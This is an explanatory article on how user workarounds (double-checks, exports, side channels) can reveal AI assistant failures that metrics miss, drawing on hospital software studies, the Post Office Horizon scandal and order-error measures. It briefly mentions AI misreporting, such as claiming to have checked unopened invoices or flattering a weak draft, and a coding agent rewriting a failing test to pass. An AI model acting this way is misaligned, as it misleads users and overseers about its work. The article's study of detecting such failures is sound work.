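# User workarounds as evidence of undetected AI failures in deployment

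## What is a workaround, and how could it reveal a hidden AI failure?

A workaround is a user's deliberate departure from the intended use of a system to get past an obstacle or a perceived fault. Researchers have studied workarounds in workplace software since the 1980s. People now work around AI assistants too, by recalculating figures, finishing drafts in another program or asking a colleague. Sometimes they do so because the assistant got something wrong, and the workaround may then point to a failure that the organisations responsible for the assistant have missed.

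In an invented but ordinary case, an AI assistant in an accounts department reads a month of supplier invoices and writes a summary with a total for each supplier. A clerk accepts the summary, then retypes every total into a spreadsheet, next to formulas that add up the invoices, and corrects the totals that differ. The manager's dashboard accurately shows that staff accept nearly all the summaries, but the manager doesn't know that the clerk redoes the sums.

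Managers could read real dashboards the same way. GitHub tells managers that a high acceptance rate for inline suggestions from its coding assistant, Copilot, indicates that the suggestions are relevant and useful, and that they can use the trend in that rate to judge whether developers trust the output. In its reference for the underlying data, GitHub explains that pressing the Copy button adds to the count of accepted code, but copying with Ctrl+C does not. A developer who copies code to check it elsewhere therefore either raises the count or leaves it unchanged. GitHub advises managers to look for patterns across several measures, but its example of a healthy pattern is steady daily use with a rising acceptance rate, which the clerk's department could also show.

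An AI assistant is software, usually running on a large language model, that answers questions, drafts text or carries out tasks at a user's request. The provider builds or supplies the assistant, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, here the clerk's employer. A task metric is a routine measure of the assistant's performance, such as its acceptance rate, benchmark score or share of thumbs-up ratings. A failure is any output or action that does not serve the user's legitimate goal or that breaks the rules set for the assistant. Failures include failures of ability, such as a wrong sum, and failures of conduct, called misbehaviour, as when an assistant reports that it has checked invoices it never opened or praises a weak draft to please its writer.

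A failure is undetected when the provider's and deployer's metrics, monitors and complaint channels do not register it. Users may still know about it. The clerk, for example, may know that the totals are unreliable but not report it. Workarounds are of interest because they can reveal this kind of unreported knowledge, but they can only reveal a failure that somebody at least suspected.

### Broad and narrow definitions

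*A chronology of definitions* traces attempts to define workarounds back to Leslie Gasser, who in 1986 described them as intentionally using computing in ways it was not designed for, or avoiding the computer and relying on other means. Alter's *Theory of Workarounds* (2014) draws on some 300 articles to define them much more broadly, as any goal-driven change to an existing way of working that people make to overcome, bypass or soften a perceived obstacle. The obstacle may be a mishap, an established practice or a manager's expectation, and the goal may be purely personal. Alter excludes accidents and mistakes, formal redesign projects, and attacks by outsiders. The clerk easily fits this definition, since one of Alter's types is manual double-checks and private records that people keep to prevent mishaps. In one example, community college staff "felt it necessary to perform manual counts"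 to verify data from the computer.

*Conceptualizing Workarounds* (Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, 2019) reviewed 84 papers to find out what behaviour researchers had described as workarounds. In the common usage it found, a user whose designed path is blocked deliberately takes another route to the same goal while the block stays in place. Requiring the same goal excludes a good deal of behaviour. For example, Alter's definition includes doctors who choose diagnosis codes for the payment attached to them, but this narrower one does not, because no designed path leads to that goal. A detour around a system flaw remains a workaround for as long as the flaw remains, even if managers endorse it.

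*Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) excludes temporary fixes while the system is down, one-time adaptations made in error, and adaptations that predate the system or come from people who do not use it. These exclusions also work well for AI. If a department goes back to calculators for an afternoon because the network has failed, that is not evidence about the quality of the assistant's sums. However, *Workarounds in Information Systems Research* (Ejnefjäll, Ågerfalk and Hedrén, 2023) found that studies still applied the word "workaround" to different phenomena.

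The narrower definition is the better starting point for finding AI failures, because when the goal is shared, an observer can ask what kept the user from reaching it by the intended route. The definition covers the clerk, even though the summary arrives on time and the clerk could use it. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk count as a block anything that hinders a user from completing the work in a satisfying way, and a well-founded doubt about the figures is such a hindrance.

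The definition is harder to apply when the provider itself recommends the behaviour. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* tells users to review, edit and verify anything the assistant creates before they rely on it. Taken literally, this makes any amount of checking part of the designed path, and the clerk is merely a conscientious user. Microsoft's guidance on a separate COPILOT worksheet function went further, telling users to use ordinary formulas such as SUM for any task requiring accuracy. (Microsoft is dropping that function, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()*.) A more useful baseline than a blanket warning is the review that the deployer's own procedure requires and that colleagues normally carry out. Glancing at the grand total is routine, whereas recomputing every line each month goes beyond that baseline. The outcome is informative in either case, because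 a corrected total is evidence of an error even if the check was compulsory.

Most style edits are not workarounds, because people expect to edit a draft, and someone who swaps one greeting for another has met no obstacle. A style edit does count if the user had asked for the house style and the assistant ignored the request, but a log of the changed words would look much the same. A user who closes the assistant and finishes the job on a calculator has also performed a workaround, while a user who gives up has not, because they found no other way to reach the goal. In both cases, the provider sees only that the session stopped.

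Standing instructions are harder to classify. Coding agents, which are assistants that edit and run software with some independence, can read a file of instructions that developers keep alongside the code. If an agent makes a failing test pass by rewriting the test, the developer might add a line that forbids it to alter tests. The provider intended people to use the file this way, but the line is still a workaround because it avoids a fault without changing the agent's underlying tendency. Such rules seem to be common. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an earlier study of 7,310 rules and 99 practitioners, in which developers said that they changed rules mainly to correct AI errors, usually by adding prohibitions. *Agent READMEs* (2025), which analysed 2,303 instruction files, found that developers had revised 67% of those for the agent Claude Code over several rounds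 of changes. Revisions alone are weak evidence of AI failures, since projects change for many reasons, and a prohibition copied from a template may not reflect any incident. A prohibition first added the day after a bad run is more worth investigating.

### Double-checks, exports and side channels

Three kinds of workaround matter most for detecting hidden failures in AI assistants. In a double-check, the user verifies the output by hand or against another source before relying on it. In an export, the user moves the output or data into another tool to inspect, correct or finish it. A side channel is an unofficial way to do the task or pass on information, such as a colleague, a paper list or an unapproved chatbot (the term has a separate meaning in computer security). The clerk combines an export with a double-check.

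Different kinds of workaround leave different evidence. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk distinguish workarounds that add a second system to the official one from those that bypass the official system, and note that only a bypass leaves the official system missing information. After the clerk's double-check, an analyst could in principle compare two figures for the same supplier. If the clerk had instead asked a colleague for the total, the assistant would have produced no figure to compare.

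Other workarounds stay inside the system. Alter recounts a case from Gasser's research in which engineers knew their software gave incorrect answers for pipes carrying hot fluids, so they entered temperature coefficients as though the pipes would run cold. The prohibition on altering tests is a similar workaround. Such workarounds are hard for a monitor to detect because the session that follows looks normal and may well succeed.

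Problems like the one that worried the clerk occur in practice. *Controlling Context* (2025), an interview study of generative AI in integrated circuit design and other high-precision work, found that the most common problem, reported by 11 interviewees, was how the tools used documents supplied to them. A tool might answer with the contents of a neighbouring table cell, or draw on a footnote instead of the more authoritative main text. Engineers corrected obvious errors using their existing working practices. *Controlling Context* (2025) argues that any claim about the tools' productivity should account for the effort spent on these corrections.

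Users complain to get somebody to act, and they rate an answer to judge it. Both take effort and do little for the task at hand, whereas a workaround gets the work done, so people have a reason to use one even when they would never file a report. Ratings are scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks and found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of 1–3% for the share of users who give such feedback. However, users who rate an answer state their opinion of it, which they don't do when they use a workaround such as retyping a number.

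Shadow IT and workarounds overlap, but they are defined differently. IBM's *What is shadow AI?* defines shadow IT as technology used on an organisation's network without the IT department's approval, knowledge or oversight, whereas a workaround is defined by its purpose. The clerk's spreadsheet is a workaround but not shadow IT, because the program is approved. An employee who has always preferred a personal chatbot, and has never met a fault in the official one, is using shadow IT but not working around anything. Someone who turns to the personal chatbot because the official assistant keeps getting a task wrong is doing both.

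### From failure to evidence in five links

A workaround can reveal a failure only if five things happen: the AI fails, the user notices or suspects the failure, the user acts on it, the action leaves a trace (a recorded pattern, such as a pasted table with altered totals), and someone correctly attributes that trace to the failure.

People often use workarounds when the system has not failed. *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers, 2022) reviewed 62 studies and found that people's reasons included distrust of the system or its data, but also poor usability, the need for a memory aid and imitation of colleagues. A clerk may retype totals because a predecessor did, long after the provider fixed the fault that started the habit. Even a workaround that comes from distrust may not indicate a failure, because the distrust can be mistaken.

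**The user notices or suspects it.** The clerk may not notice a total taken from the neighbouring row, because it still looks plausible. Some misbehaviour is even harder to spot. A flattered user has little reason to look for a fault, and a user who is falsely told that the work is done has no prompt to check it. If the clerk sees nothing odd, the wrong figure goes into the accounts, and the session looks the same as a successful one to anyone outside it.

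**The user acts.** Alter's preconditions for a workaround include the ability to think of one and carry it out. A clerk without access to the invoices cannot recompute the totals, and a clerk with ten minutes until a deadline may leave a doubtful figure uncorrected. Other users will complain or give up, which may leave different evidence.

**The action must leave a trace.** Working on paper or asking a colleague leaves no trace that a computer can read. Even when the user works on a screen, the revealing step often happens in a program that the assistant's provider cannot see. The clerk corrects the assistant's output in a spreadsheet, so the assistant's log ends with the clerk accepting it. *A chronology of definitions* observes that workarounds by their nature tend to be invisible to the organisation.

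**Someone attributes the trace correctly.** An analyst has to decide whether anything failed and, if so, what. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a university project meant to let non-technical staff query a spending log through Microsoft Copilot. The project expected the log to exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, which would not fit into the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so Lee wrote a script to condense the data first. Someone who found the script might well conclude that the assistant had been giving wrong answers, when the obstacle was a limit on size. People who saw only the finished tool could miss the limitation altogether because, as Lee and colleagues point out, such unofficial systems obscure it.

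The user's request may also be at fault. In a study of 897 users, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) added "erroneous prompting" to its list of failure types, for cases where a person has a plausible use in mind but gives instructions that are incomplete or wrong for the task. A clerk who asks for totals without saying whether to include tax will correct many figures, and an analyst who sees only the corrections will blame the AI's arithmetic.

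Workarounds with no failure behind them lower a trace's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real failures. Failures that nobody notices, acts on or records lower its sensitivity, the share of real failures that leave the trace. These losses multiply. If half of the remaining failures were lost at each of four steps (noticing, acting, recording and attribution), only one in sixteen would be correctly identified from a trace. An absence of workarounds is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is working well.

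## What have workarounds revealed about hospital and office software?

Researchers have studied workarounds most closely in hospitals, where they could watch staff as well as read the computer's records. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008), a thorough early study, examined two of the barcode systems that nurses use when they give medication. The nurse scans a code on the drug packet and another on the patient's wristband, and the computer raises an alert if the drug doesn't match the patient or the order. The study covered five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006: a 470-bed teaching hospital in the Midwest and a four-hospital group on the East Coast with 929 beds.

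The researchers combined five methods. They observed nurses giving medication at two hospitals, and interviewed 29 nurses as well as pharmacists, managers and IT staff. They sat in on meetings about the system, and one researcher joined a team that listed 202 ways the medication process could go wrong, 92 of them involving the barcode system. They analysed a month of override logs from the four East Coast hospitals. A nurse overrides the system by recording a drug as given without a confirming scan, and the system then asks for a reason.

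Koppel and colleagues identified 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff skipped a step, such as scanning the patient. In another, they recorded the drug before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, they changed or added a step, such as muting the alarm to avoid disturbing patients. The researchers also identified 31 probable causes, many of them mundane. Some barcodes wouldn't scan because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan the barcode, patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, and batteries died.

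Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of about 308,000 drug administrations and 4.2% of about 142,000 patient identity checks. Of the 31,772 medication overrides, 24,620 had explanations that amounted to "it won't scan", although the counts for different causes overlap. The log showed that scanning often failed, but not whether to replace the scanners or reprint the barcodes. The researchers therefore used it to decide what to observe and ask about next.

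The log also provided evidence of only three of the 15 types of workaround. The researchers learned of the other 12 by watching, asking and attending meetings. For example, nurses stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs and supply cupboards, or wore them on belt rings. When a nurse scans a copy, the computer registers a correct match even if the patient is in another room. A hospital that judged compliance by its override rate could therefore see that rate improve as spare barcodes became more common.

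### From a bulky cart to the wrong patient

One of the 15 workarounds arose from the wheeled cart that held the computer displaying the alerts. The cart was often too big for the patient's room or plugged into a socket in the corridor. Staff who had seen batteries fail kept their carts plugged in, and the constant charging made the batteries fail sooner.

A nurse in this position scanned the drug in the corridor, then carried it and the scanner to the bedside and scanned the patient's wristband. If the drug was meant for someone else, the warning appeared on the cart outside, where the nurse could not see it. The nurse could therefore give a patient the wrong medicine even after scanning both codes as the rules required.

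Koppel and colleagues listed the errors that each workaround made possible, but did not count how many errors or injuries occurred. The workarounds did put a real protection at risk. In a single year at the East Coast hospitals, nurses apparently changed the drug or the patient after 23,828 alerts. The study also led to repairs. One hospital group replaced the batteries in all its machines, and the suppliers modified hardware and software in response to some of the findings.

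### Workarounds in electronic health records

An electronic health record is the software in which staff keep a patient's notes, orders and test results. It covers far more of a hospital's work than a barcode scanner does, and people work around it for more varied reasons. For *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* (2017), Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues observed and interviewed 31 physicians, 13 nurses and three clerks at a large Dutch university hospital. They identified 15 reasons for workarounds from about 200 hours of video.

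Some of these workarounds were evidence of specific defects. Staff repeatedly adjusted order sets, which are ready-made bundles of tests and treatments, because they knew the sets contained mistakes. The repetition suggests that nobody had corrected the originals. Elsewhere, the system offered prednisone, a steroid, in doses of 2.5 or 5 milligrams when a doctor needed 3.75.

Other workarounds revealed more about the users than about the software. One physician retyped patient data into a letter because she did not know that the system could import it. Others took notes on paper so that they could keep eye contact with the patient, and typed them up afterwards. Some users copied a colleague's workaround. A physician heard that the newborn unit could attach free text to its patient lists, found the hidden function and told colleagues in other departments, who soon filled the newborn unit's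 field with their own notes. The spread of this workaround showed that many departments wanted a feature they lacked, but twenty people using it would not have meant that twenty people had separately discovered a fault.

The same hospital study gave rise to the Sociotechnical EHR Workaround Analysis (SEWA) framework in 2019. Analysts use SEWA to examine why people use a workaround, whom it affects, how it affects safety, quality and efficiency, and characteristics such as whether it is avoidable or leads to further workarounds. In their 2022 review, Blijleven and colleagues added seven reasons to the framework, including poor data quality and lack of trust. They cite 18 works for technical failures, 16 for poor usability and eight for lack of trust. Distrust of the information, the motive most relevant to an assistant's wrong answers, is therefore well documented but far from the usual explanation.

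Workarounds can persist long after a new system is introduced. Boonstra and colleagues interviewed staff and observed users in another Dutch hospital more than two years after it had introduced its record system, and found 11 workarounds still in use. Nurses and physicians said that warnings popped up so often that they closed them unread. Some physicians clicked "start patient visit" before the patient had arrived, because the system would not otherwise accept an order for blood tests. If the patient never came, the record would still show an ordinary visit, and the hospital could bill for tests that had not taken place.

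*Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems* (Doctor, Hennrich and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 people at three German hospitals and one American one. Several accounts concerned unreliable information. One interviewee said, "I can't rely on anything at all to be up to date", and the researchers report that such distrust could lead staff to repeat diagnostic procedures whose results were already in the system. Repeating a scan is expensive, but it gives the hospital two results to compare. The interviews cannot establish how common the practice is, because the researchers recruited through personal contacts and senior clinicians and relied on self-reports.

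### How many causes were system faults?

Three of these studies sort the causes of workarounds into groups, which allows a rough comparison.

| Study | Causes | Technology | Organisation | Tasks | People | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koppel and colleagues, 2008 | 31 | 11 (35%) | 12 (39%) | 3 (10%) | 2 (6%), both concerning patients | 3 (10%), physical surroundings |
| Blijleven and colleagues, 2017 | 15 | 4 (27%) | 4 (27%) | 2 (13%) | 5 (33%) | none |
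| Doctor and colleagues, 2025 | 18 | 6 (33%) | 4 (22%) | none | 4 (22%) | 4 (22%), such as regulation and funding |

Technology makes up about a quarter to a third of the causes, but most of that share is poor fit rather than malfunction. In the barcode study, only three of the 31 causes are clearly malfunctions: lost network connections, dead batteries or broken equipment, and unexplained scanning failures. The other two lists have one each, technical problems such as crashes in the Dutch hospital and system unavailability in the 2025 interviews. Clear malfunctions therefore make up less than a tenth of the causes in every study. The rest of the technology column consists largely of complaints such as too many screens, missing functions and charts that the software could not draw. It also includes excessive trust in the barcode system, which led some nurses to skip the visual check of the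 drug's name and dose.

The share due to local policy is harder to isolate. Some organisational causes were clearly management decisions, such as the Dutch hospital's choice not to transfer laboratory results more than five years old to its new system. Others depended on stocking, training or staffing. The Dutch study also classes the missing prednisone dose as organisational, although another analyst might reasonably call it a design fault.

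These percentages describe kinds of cause, not incidents. "It won't scan" is one cause among 31, yet staff gave reasons of that sort for most of the medication overrides. So none of the studies shows what proportion of all workarounds arose from a fault.

### Shadow spreadsheets and other private systems

Office workers compensated for faulty software long before these hospital studies. In the 1980s, the engineers Gasser studied did so by entering false pipe temperatures. Those entries were precise evidence of a fault, but only to someone who knew the real temperatures.

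A shadow spreadsheet, which staff keep for themselves to do a job that the official system does badly or not at all, is often easier to interpret. Doctor and colleagues interviewed one person who had helped build an Excel list of patients and their rehabilitation requests, with a column for each step of the process, because the hospital's software could not show how far a request had progressed. The column headings were practically a specification for the missing feature. Staff in the 2017 Dutch study likewise recorded patients' bleeding episodes in a separate database because the official system accepted only one entry a minute.

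Neither example shows that the official system had produced a wrong figure, but the accounts clerk's corrected totals would. The contents of people's private files therefore matter more than their existence. Extra columns suggest that the official system lacks something, whereas different values in the same columns suggest that one of the two records is wrong.

### How a workaround hides the fault

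A successful workaround removes the trouble that might have prompted a repair. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson found in 2003 that nurses fixed the immediate problem and seldom reported its cause. Blijleven and colleagues similarly argue that when users of health record systems work around a problem instead of telling the designers, the problem stays hidden and nobody improves the system.

Reporting a workaround does not always lead to a fix. At the hospitals in the barcode study, staff frequently reported persistent workarounds, committees discussed them routinely and suppliers knew of many, but the information did not reliably reach someone who could act on it. Koppel and colleagues write that the causes were "hiding in plain sight", partly because responsibility for the system was spread over many units and partly because people had faith in the technology.

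A workaround can also become so normal that nobody regards it as one. Koppel and colleagues warn that they may have missed some that hospitals had already adopted as "best practices". This had happened at one hospital in the 2025 interviews, where the software marked a dangerously low blood value in red but notified nobody, so the laboratory had standing instructions to telephone the ward. A researcher who looked only for departures from procedure would miss this workaround.

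People may also conceal their workarounds. Doctor and colleagues expected their interviewees to fear being disciplined, and distanced themselves from hospital management. Koppel and colleagues recommend coaching staff rather than punishing them. Punishment might reduce the number of visible workarounds without removing any of their causes.

### The Post Office Horizon case

In Britain, users' attempts to cope with a faulty accounting system helped conceal its errors and in some cases exposed the users to prosecution. The state-owned Post Office began installing the system, Horizon, in its branches in 1999. Defects in the software, which Fujitsu supplied, sometimes made a branch's accounts show losses that had never occurred. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known of such errors in the first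 version, which ran until 2010. Yet for all practical purposes, the company maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate".

The company held subpostmasters, the self-employed managers who ran branches, responsible for the apparent losses. Parmod Kalia told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2022) that shortfalls under manual bookkeeping had been perhaps £20 or £30. From about January 2001, with Horizon in use, they rose to £100 or £150 and eventually to thousands. Kalia covered them with money from the adjoining shop until he no longer could, and then declared cash the branch did not have.

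Both responses made the accounts balance. Paying was hardly a workaround from the company's point of view, because the company wanted it. Sarah Osolinski, who also ran a branch, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2022) that trainers had said "to balance to nil", which meant dealing with any shortage before starting the next accounting period. Declaring non-existent cash was a real workaround, because it put an untrue entry into the system to get past a fault, as the engineers' false temperatures did. It was also dangerous, because prosecutors could treat an untrue entry in a set of accounts as a crime.

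Subpostmasters also found it hard to prove that the system was wrong. Osolinski said balancing was fairly easy while the branch still had paper dockets and cheques, but once pension books were phased out, "there was nothing to check back". Brian Skirrow, who ran a branch in Cumbria, repeatedly rang the helpline about shortfalls. According to a summary of evidence read to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2022), helpline staff told him to put the cash in, and he paid about £15,000 of his own money.

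The payments left a pattern that an investigator could have examined. In Kalia's account, shortfalls were several times larger after the computer replaced the manual books. Theft or careless staff could explain such a change in a single branch, but it would have been much harder for them to explain a similar jump across many unconnected branches soon after each received the same software.

The company's investigators had not looked into claims that the computer was to blame, according to a 2013 report commissioned by the company's own legal chief and described in Computer Weekly's *Post Office investigators saw subpostmasters as 'enemies'*. Computer Weekly's *Post Office boosted its 'coffers' as Horizon system threw up unexplained shortfalls* reports that John Peberdy, a former president of the subpostmasters' federation, gave the inquiry a financial reason for this. He said that the company,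 whose business was under pressure, had been keen for subpostmasters to cover the shortfalls rather than to find out what caused them.

Prosecutors used figures from the Post Office's Horizon system to argue that money was missing and that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain it. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases based on Horizon evidence. Subpostmasters had complained of false data almost from the start, but the company rejected their complaints. They began to succeed only after they combined their cases. They formed a campaign group in 2009 and later brought a joint claim with about 555 claimants, and in 2019 a High Court judge accepted their main contentions.

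Many subpostmasters still settle discrepancies privately. YouGov's *Horizon Inquiry* (2024), a survey of 1,015 subpostmasters for the inquiry, found that 69% had experienced an unexplained discrepancy since January 2020. Of those, 74% said they generally resolved such discrepancies themselves or with the branch's money, while 34% mentioned the official dispute function and 19% the support centre (respondents could choose more than one answer). Only 16% of those invited took part, and people with grievances may have been more likely to reply. An unexplained discrepancy may also be a counting mistake rather than a software error. Even so, a count of formal disputes would miss many of the discrepancies these subpostmasters described.

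Some of them had never suspected the software. One told YouGov that they had often paid shortfalls in the hundreds of pounds without question, because they assumed "The computer can't be wrong".

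## Can a pattern in user behaviour become a tested measure of error?

Observing and interviewing staff, as the barcode researchers did, takes months and covers only the wards researchers visit. A hospital's log of orders covers every ward, but most entries could have several explanations. In 2010 a team led by Jason Adelman, a physician who studies patient safety, tested a pattern specific enough that it probably meant a clinician had ordered something for the wrong patient.

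Suppose a doctor wants an antibiotic for one patient but has another patient's record open. The doctor signs the order, notices the name, cancels the order and enters it again in the right record. The team called this sequence retract-and-reorder. A computer can find it in the log by applying three conditions, which *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* sets out:

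1. A clinician cancels an order within 10 minutes of placing it.
2. Within the next 10 minutes, the same clinician places an identical order.
3. The second order is for a different patient.

These conditions rule out many explanations other than error. For example, few patients change enough in ten minutes to make an order unnecessary, and a colleague who disagreed with the treatment would cancel the order under their own name. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) present this reasoning as a general model in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*. They treat a quickly cancelled order as a mistake, the order that replaces it as the correction, and the difference between the two as evidence of the type of mistake. Cancelling an order is a normal use of the software, not a workaround, but analysts can test the trace it leaves in the same way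 they would test a workaround's.

### Asking clinicians what happened

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues telephoned clinicians soon after the computer had flagged their orders, to check how often the flags were right. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2013) reports that 170 of 223 flagged events were wrong-patient orders, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 76.2% (95% confidence interval 70.6% to 81.9%). Some false positives in this kind of search are coincidences, such as when a clinician cancels a duplicate order and then happens to order the same thing for the next patient.

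The team then applied the search to a full year of orders at four hospitals and estimated that clinicians had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or about 1,300 per hospital. Earlier estimates, based on voluntary reports to a national database, gave a mean of nine such errors per hospital per year. The two figures come from different hospitals and years, and the search counts slips that clinicians corrected within minutes, which few people would think to report. The gap therefore overstates how many serious errors went unreported, but it does show that reporting systems capture few of the errors that users fix themselves.

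The interviews, conducted soon after the event, also showed that interruptions accounted for 80.6% of the errors. Clicking on the name next to the intended one in a list accounted for only 10.6% of the errors, although focus groups and surveys had suggested that this was the cause.

The researchers had thousands of events to count, so they could test remedies. In a trial covering 901,776 ordering sessions, Adelman and colleagues found that an alert asking clinicians to verify the patient's identity lowered the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16%. Making clinicians re-enter the identification lowered the odds by 40%.

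A later trial tested official advice that clinicians should have only one patient's record open at a time. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?* reports an error rate of 88 per 100,000 ordering sessions among clinicians restricted to one record and 91 among those allowed four. Clinicians allowed four usually had only one open when they ordered, which weakened the comparison. Further studies also found no benefit, and the US government's SAFER Guide, which recommends practices for safe record systems, has dropped the advice. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, add that clinicians had used risky workarounds for the restriction, such as borrowing a colleague's log-in or giving orders verbally. Both could hide an error from a search that depends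 on the same clinician's name appearing at every step.

### Wrong doses, routes and frequencies

If the changed element shows the type of error, the method should also detect errors other than wrong-patient orders. In *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations*, their 2022 final report to a US health research agency, Adelman, Thummala and colleagues tested it on orders that a clinician cancelled and replaced for the same patient with one change. A doctor might have changed the dose from 20 to 40 milligrams, or the route from oral to intravenous.

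Every 30 minutes, a program searched a copy of the live database and put the details of each match into a survey form. A researcher telephoned the clinician within six hours and asked why they had placed the order, why they had cancelled it, who had prompted the cancellation and why the new order was different. These open questions let clinicians describe a mistake without first having to admit to one.

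Two clinicians on the research team then independently judged whether each account described an error, and a third settled disagreements. They counted an order as an error if the ordering clinician had placed it unintentionally, lacked the necessary knowledge, failed to follow a protocol or chosen something clinically inappropriate. They counted an event as a false positive if the change reflected clinical judgement, new information about the patient or a practical matter such as which tablets the pharmacy stocked. In describing the method, Spector and colleagues instruct reviewers to record doubtful cases as false positives, which makes the PPV conservative.

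The researchers aimed for a positive predictive value (PPV) above 75%. For the new measures, they allowed 30 minutes for the cancellation and 10 minutes for the replacement. They also retested the wrong-patient measure with cancellation limits of 10 and 30 minutes.

| What changed | Events investigated | Confirmed errors | PPV (95% interval) | PPV in a second record system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
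| Dose, by at least 10% | 279 | 214 | 76.7% (71.3–81.5) | 74.6% |
| Dose, patients aged 21 or under | 72 | 61 | 84.7% (74.3–92.1) | not reported |
| Frequency | 118 | 103 | 87.3% (79.9–92.7) | 80.8% |
| Route | 108 | 92 | 85.2% (77.1–91.3) | 80.0% |
| Regular or as-needed | 51 | 40 | 78.4% (64.7–88.7) | testing unfinished |
| Patient, cancelled within 10 minutes | 245 | 188 | 76.7% (70.9–81.9) | not reported |
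| Patient, cancelled within 30 minutes | 329 | 212 | 64.4% (59.0–69.6) | not reported |

The wrong-patient result at 10 minutes almost exactly matches the 76.2% from the original study, which used different software in a different hospital group. The new measures also performed fairly well in the second record system, although the dose measure fell just short of the target there.

A time limit that suits one type of error may not suit another. Extending the window for wrong-patient errors from 10 to 30 minutes added 84 events, of which only 24 (29%) were wrong-patient errors. In a preliminary analysis of about 6.2 million orders by Spector and colleagues, the same extension for wrong-frequency errors raised the number of events found from 8,560 to 13,186, while the positive predictive value (PPV) went from 84% to 86%.

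The researchers also refined the searches by studying the false alarms. When clinicians replaced a 40-milligram order with two of 20, the total dose had not changed, so the team excluded such cases. The size of a change can also help identify errors. Changing an insulin order from 29 to 30 units may reflect what is available, whereas changing it from 3 to 30 probably indicates an error.

Adelman and colleagues also tested the simplest pattern, any order that a clinician placed and then cancelled within 30 minutes. Of 344 such events, 75.6% were errors of some kind. This PPV is close to that of the dose measure, so requiring a replacement order does not necessarily reduce false alarms. But the replacement order does let the computer identify the type of error, which a hospital needs to know to choose a remedy.

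For these figures, the researchers telephoned a convenience sample of clinicians on weekdays during office hours, so the PPV could be different at night or at weekends. Some clinicians may also have been reluctant to admit a mistake, which would make the true PPV higher than the reported one.

### What a PPV leaves out

A PPV covers only flagged events, so an error that nobody retracted does not affect it. The PPV would have been 76.2% whether clinicians at the four hospitals had missed ten wrong-patient orders or ten thousand. Correcting for missed errors requires other evidence, such as a check of orders that nobody retracted.

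Spector and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture errors that reach the patient. They argue that near misses are still useful because they have the same causes as harmful errors and may be up to 100 times as frequent. This supports using near misses to test, for example, a remedy for interruptions, but it is a weaker reason to use them to estimate harm, because the errors that people catch within minutes may be the conspicuous ones. A falling count could also mean either that clinicians are making fewer errors or that they are noticing fewer of them.

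The method carries over to AI assistants only by analogy, because most of the errors it detects are the clinician's own. In the 2022 report, 97% of wrong-patient errors were slips or lapses in carrying out a sound plan, and the clinician who placed the order caught 93% of them. These clinicians already knew which patient they meant, whereas the accounts clerk who receives a wrong total from an assistant has to work out the right one before correcting it.

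Medication orders with the wrong dose, route or frequency are a closer parallel to an assistant's factual mistakes. Between 62% and 69% of those ordering errors were faults in the plan itself, often because the clinician had not adjusted the order for the patient's weight, age or test results. Pharmacists and other colleagues caught a substantial share of them. A similar trace for an assistant's mistakes might depend just as heavily on whether a second knowledgeable person reads the output.

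### Broken alerts and cranky comments

Alert rules provide a more direct test, because here the fault lies in the software's advice. A hospital's record system checks each patient's data against a set of rules and displays an alert when one applies, for example to recommend a missing drug. A clinician who disagrees can override the alert and type a reason. Nobody at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, had been using these reasons to look for faults when a student researcher reading them noticed that some were remarkably angry.

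Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, investigated whether angry comments about alerts were justified. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of those rules drew ten or more comments. The researchers sampled up to 50 comments for each of the 120 rules, 4,868 in all, and checked the disputed alerts against the patients' records and the rules' logic. They called a rule broken if it had fired at least once in violation of its own stated logic. They said a rule "could be improved" if it worked as written but didn't account for something important in the record.

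The researchers found 62 broken rules, 13 that could be improved and 45 with no fault. The 75 faulty rules made up about 26% of the system's active rules. That is a minimum, because the researchers did not examine the 162 rules with few or no comments. But a rule counted as broken if it misfired even once, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of alerts were wrong.

The comments often pointed to the cause. One rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients who were already taking one. One clinician wrote, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" The software classified carvedilol as an alpha/beta blocker, a class the rule did not include. Another rule warned of low or missing potassium results. It misfired when the laboratory replaced the number with a word such as "hemolyzed", meaning that the blood sample was damaged. Alerts from that rule fell from 977 to 474 a week after the hospital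 group repaired it.

### Why counting comments failed

Reading tens of thousands of comments takes time, so the researchers tested three ways of ranking the rules to put the faulty ones first. They judged each ranking by how many of its first 20 rules were faulty and by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because most of the 120 rules were faulty, a random ranking would have had about 12 faulty rules in its first 20.

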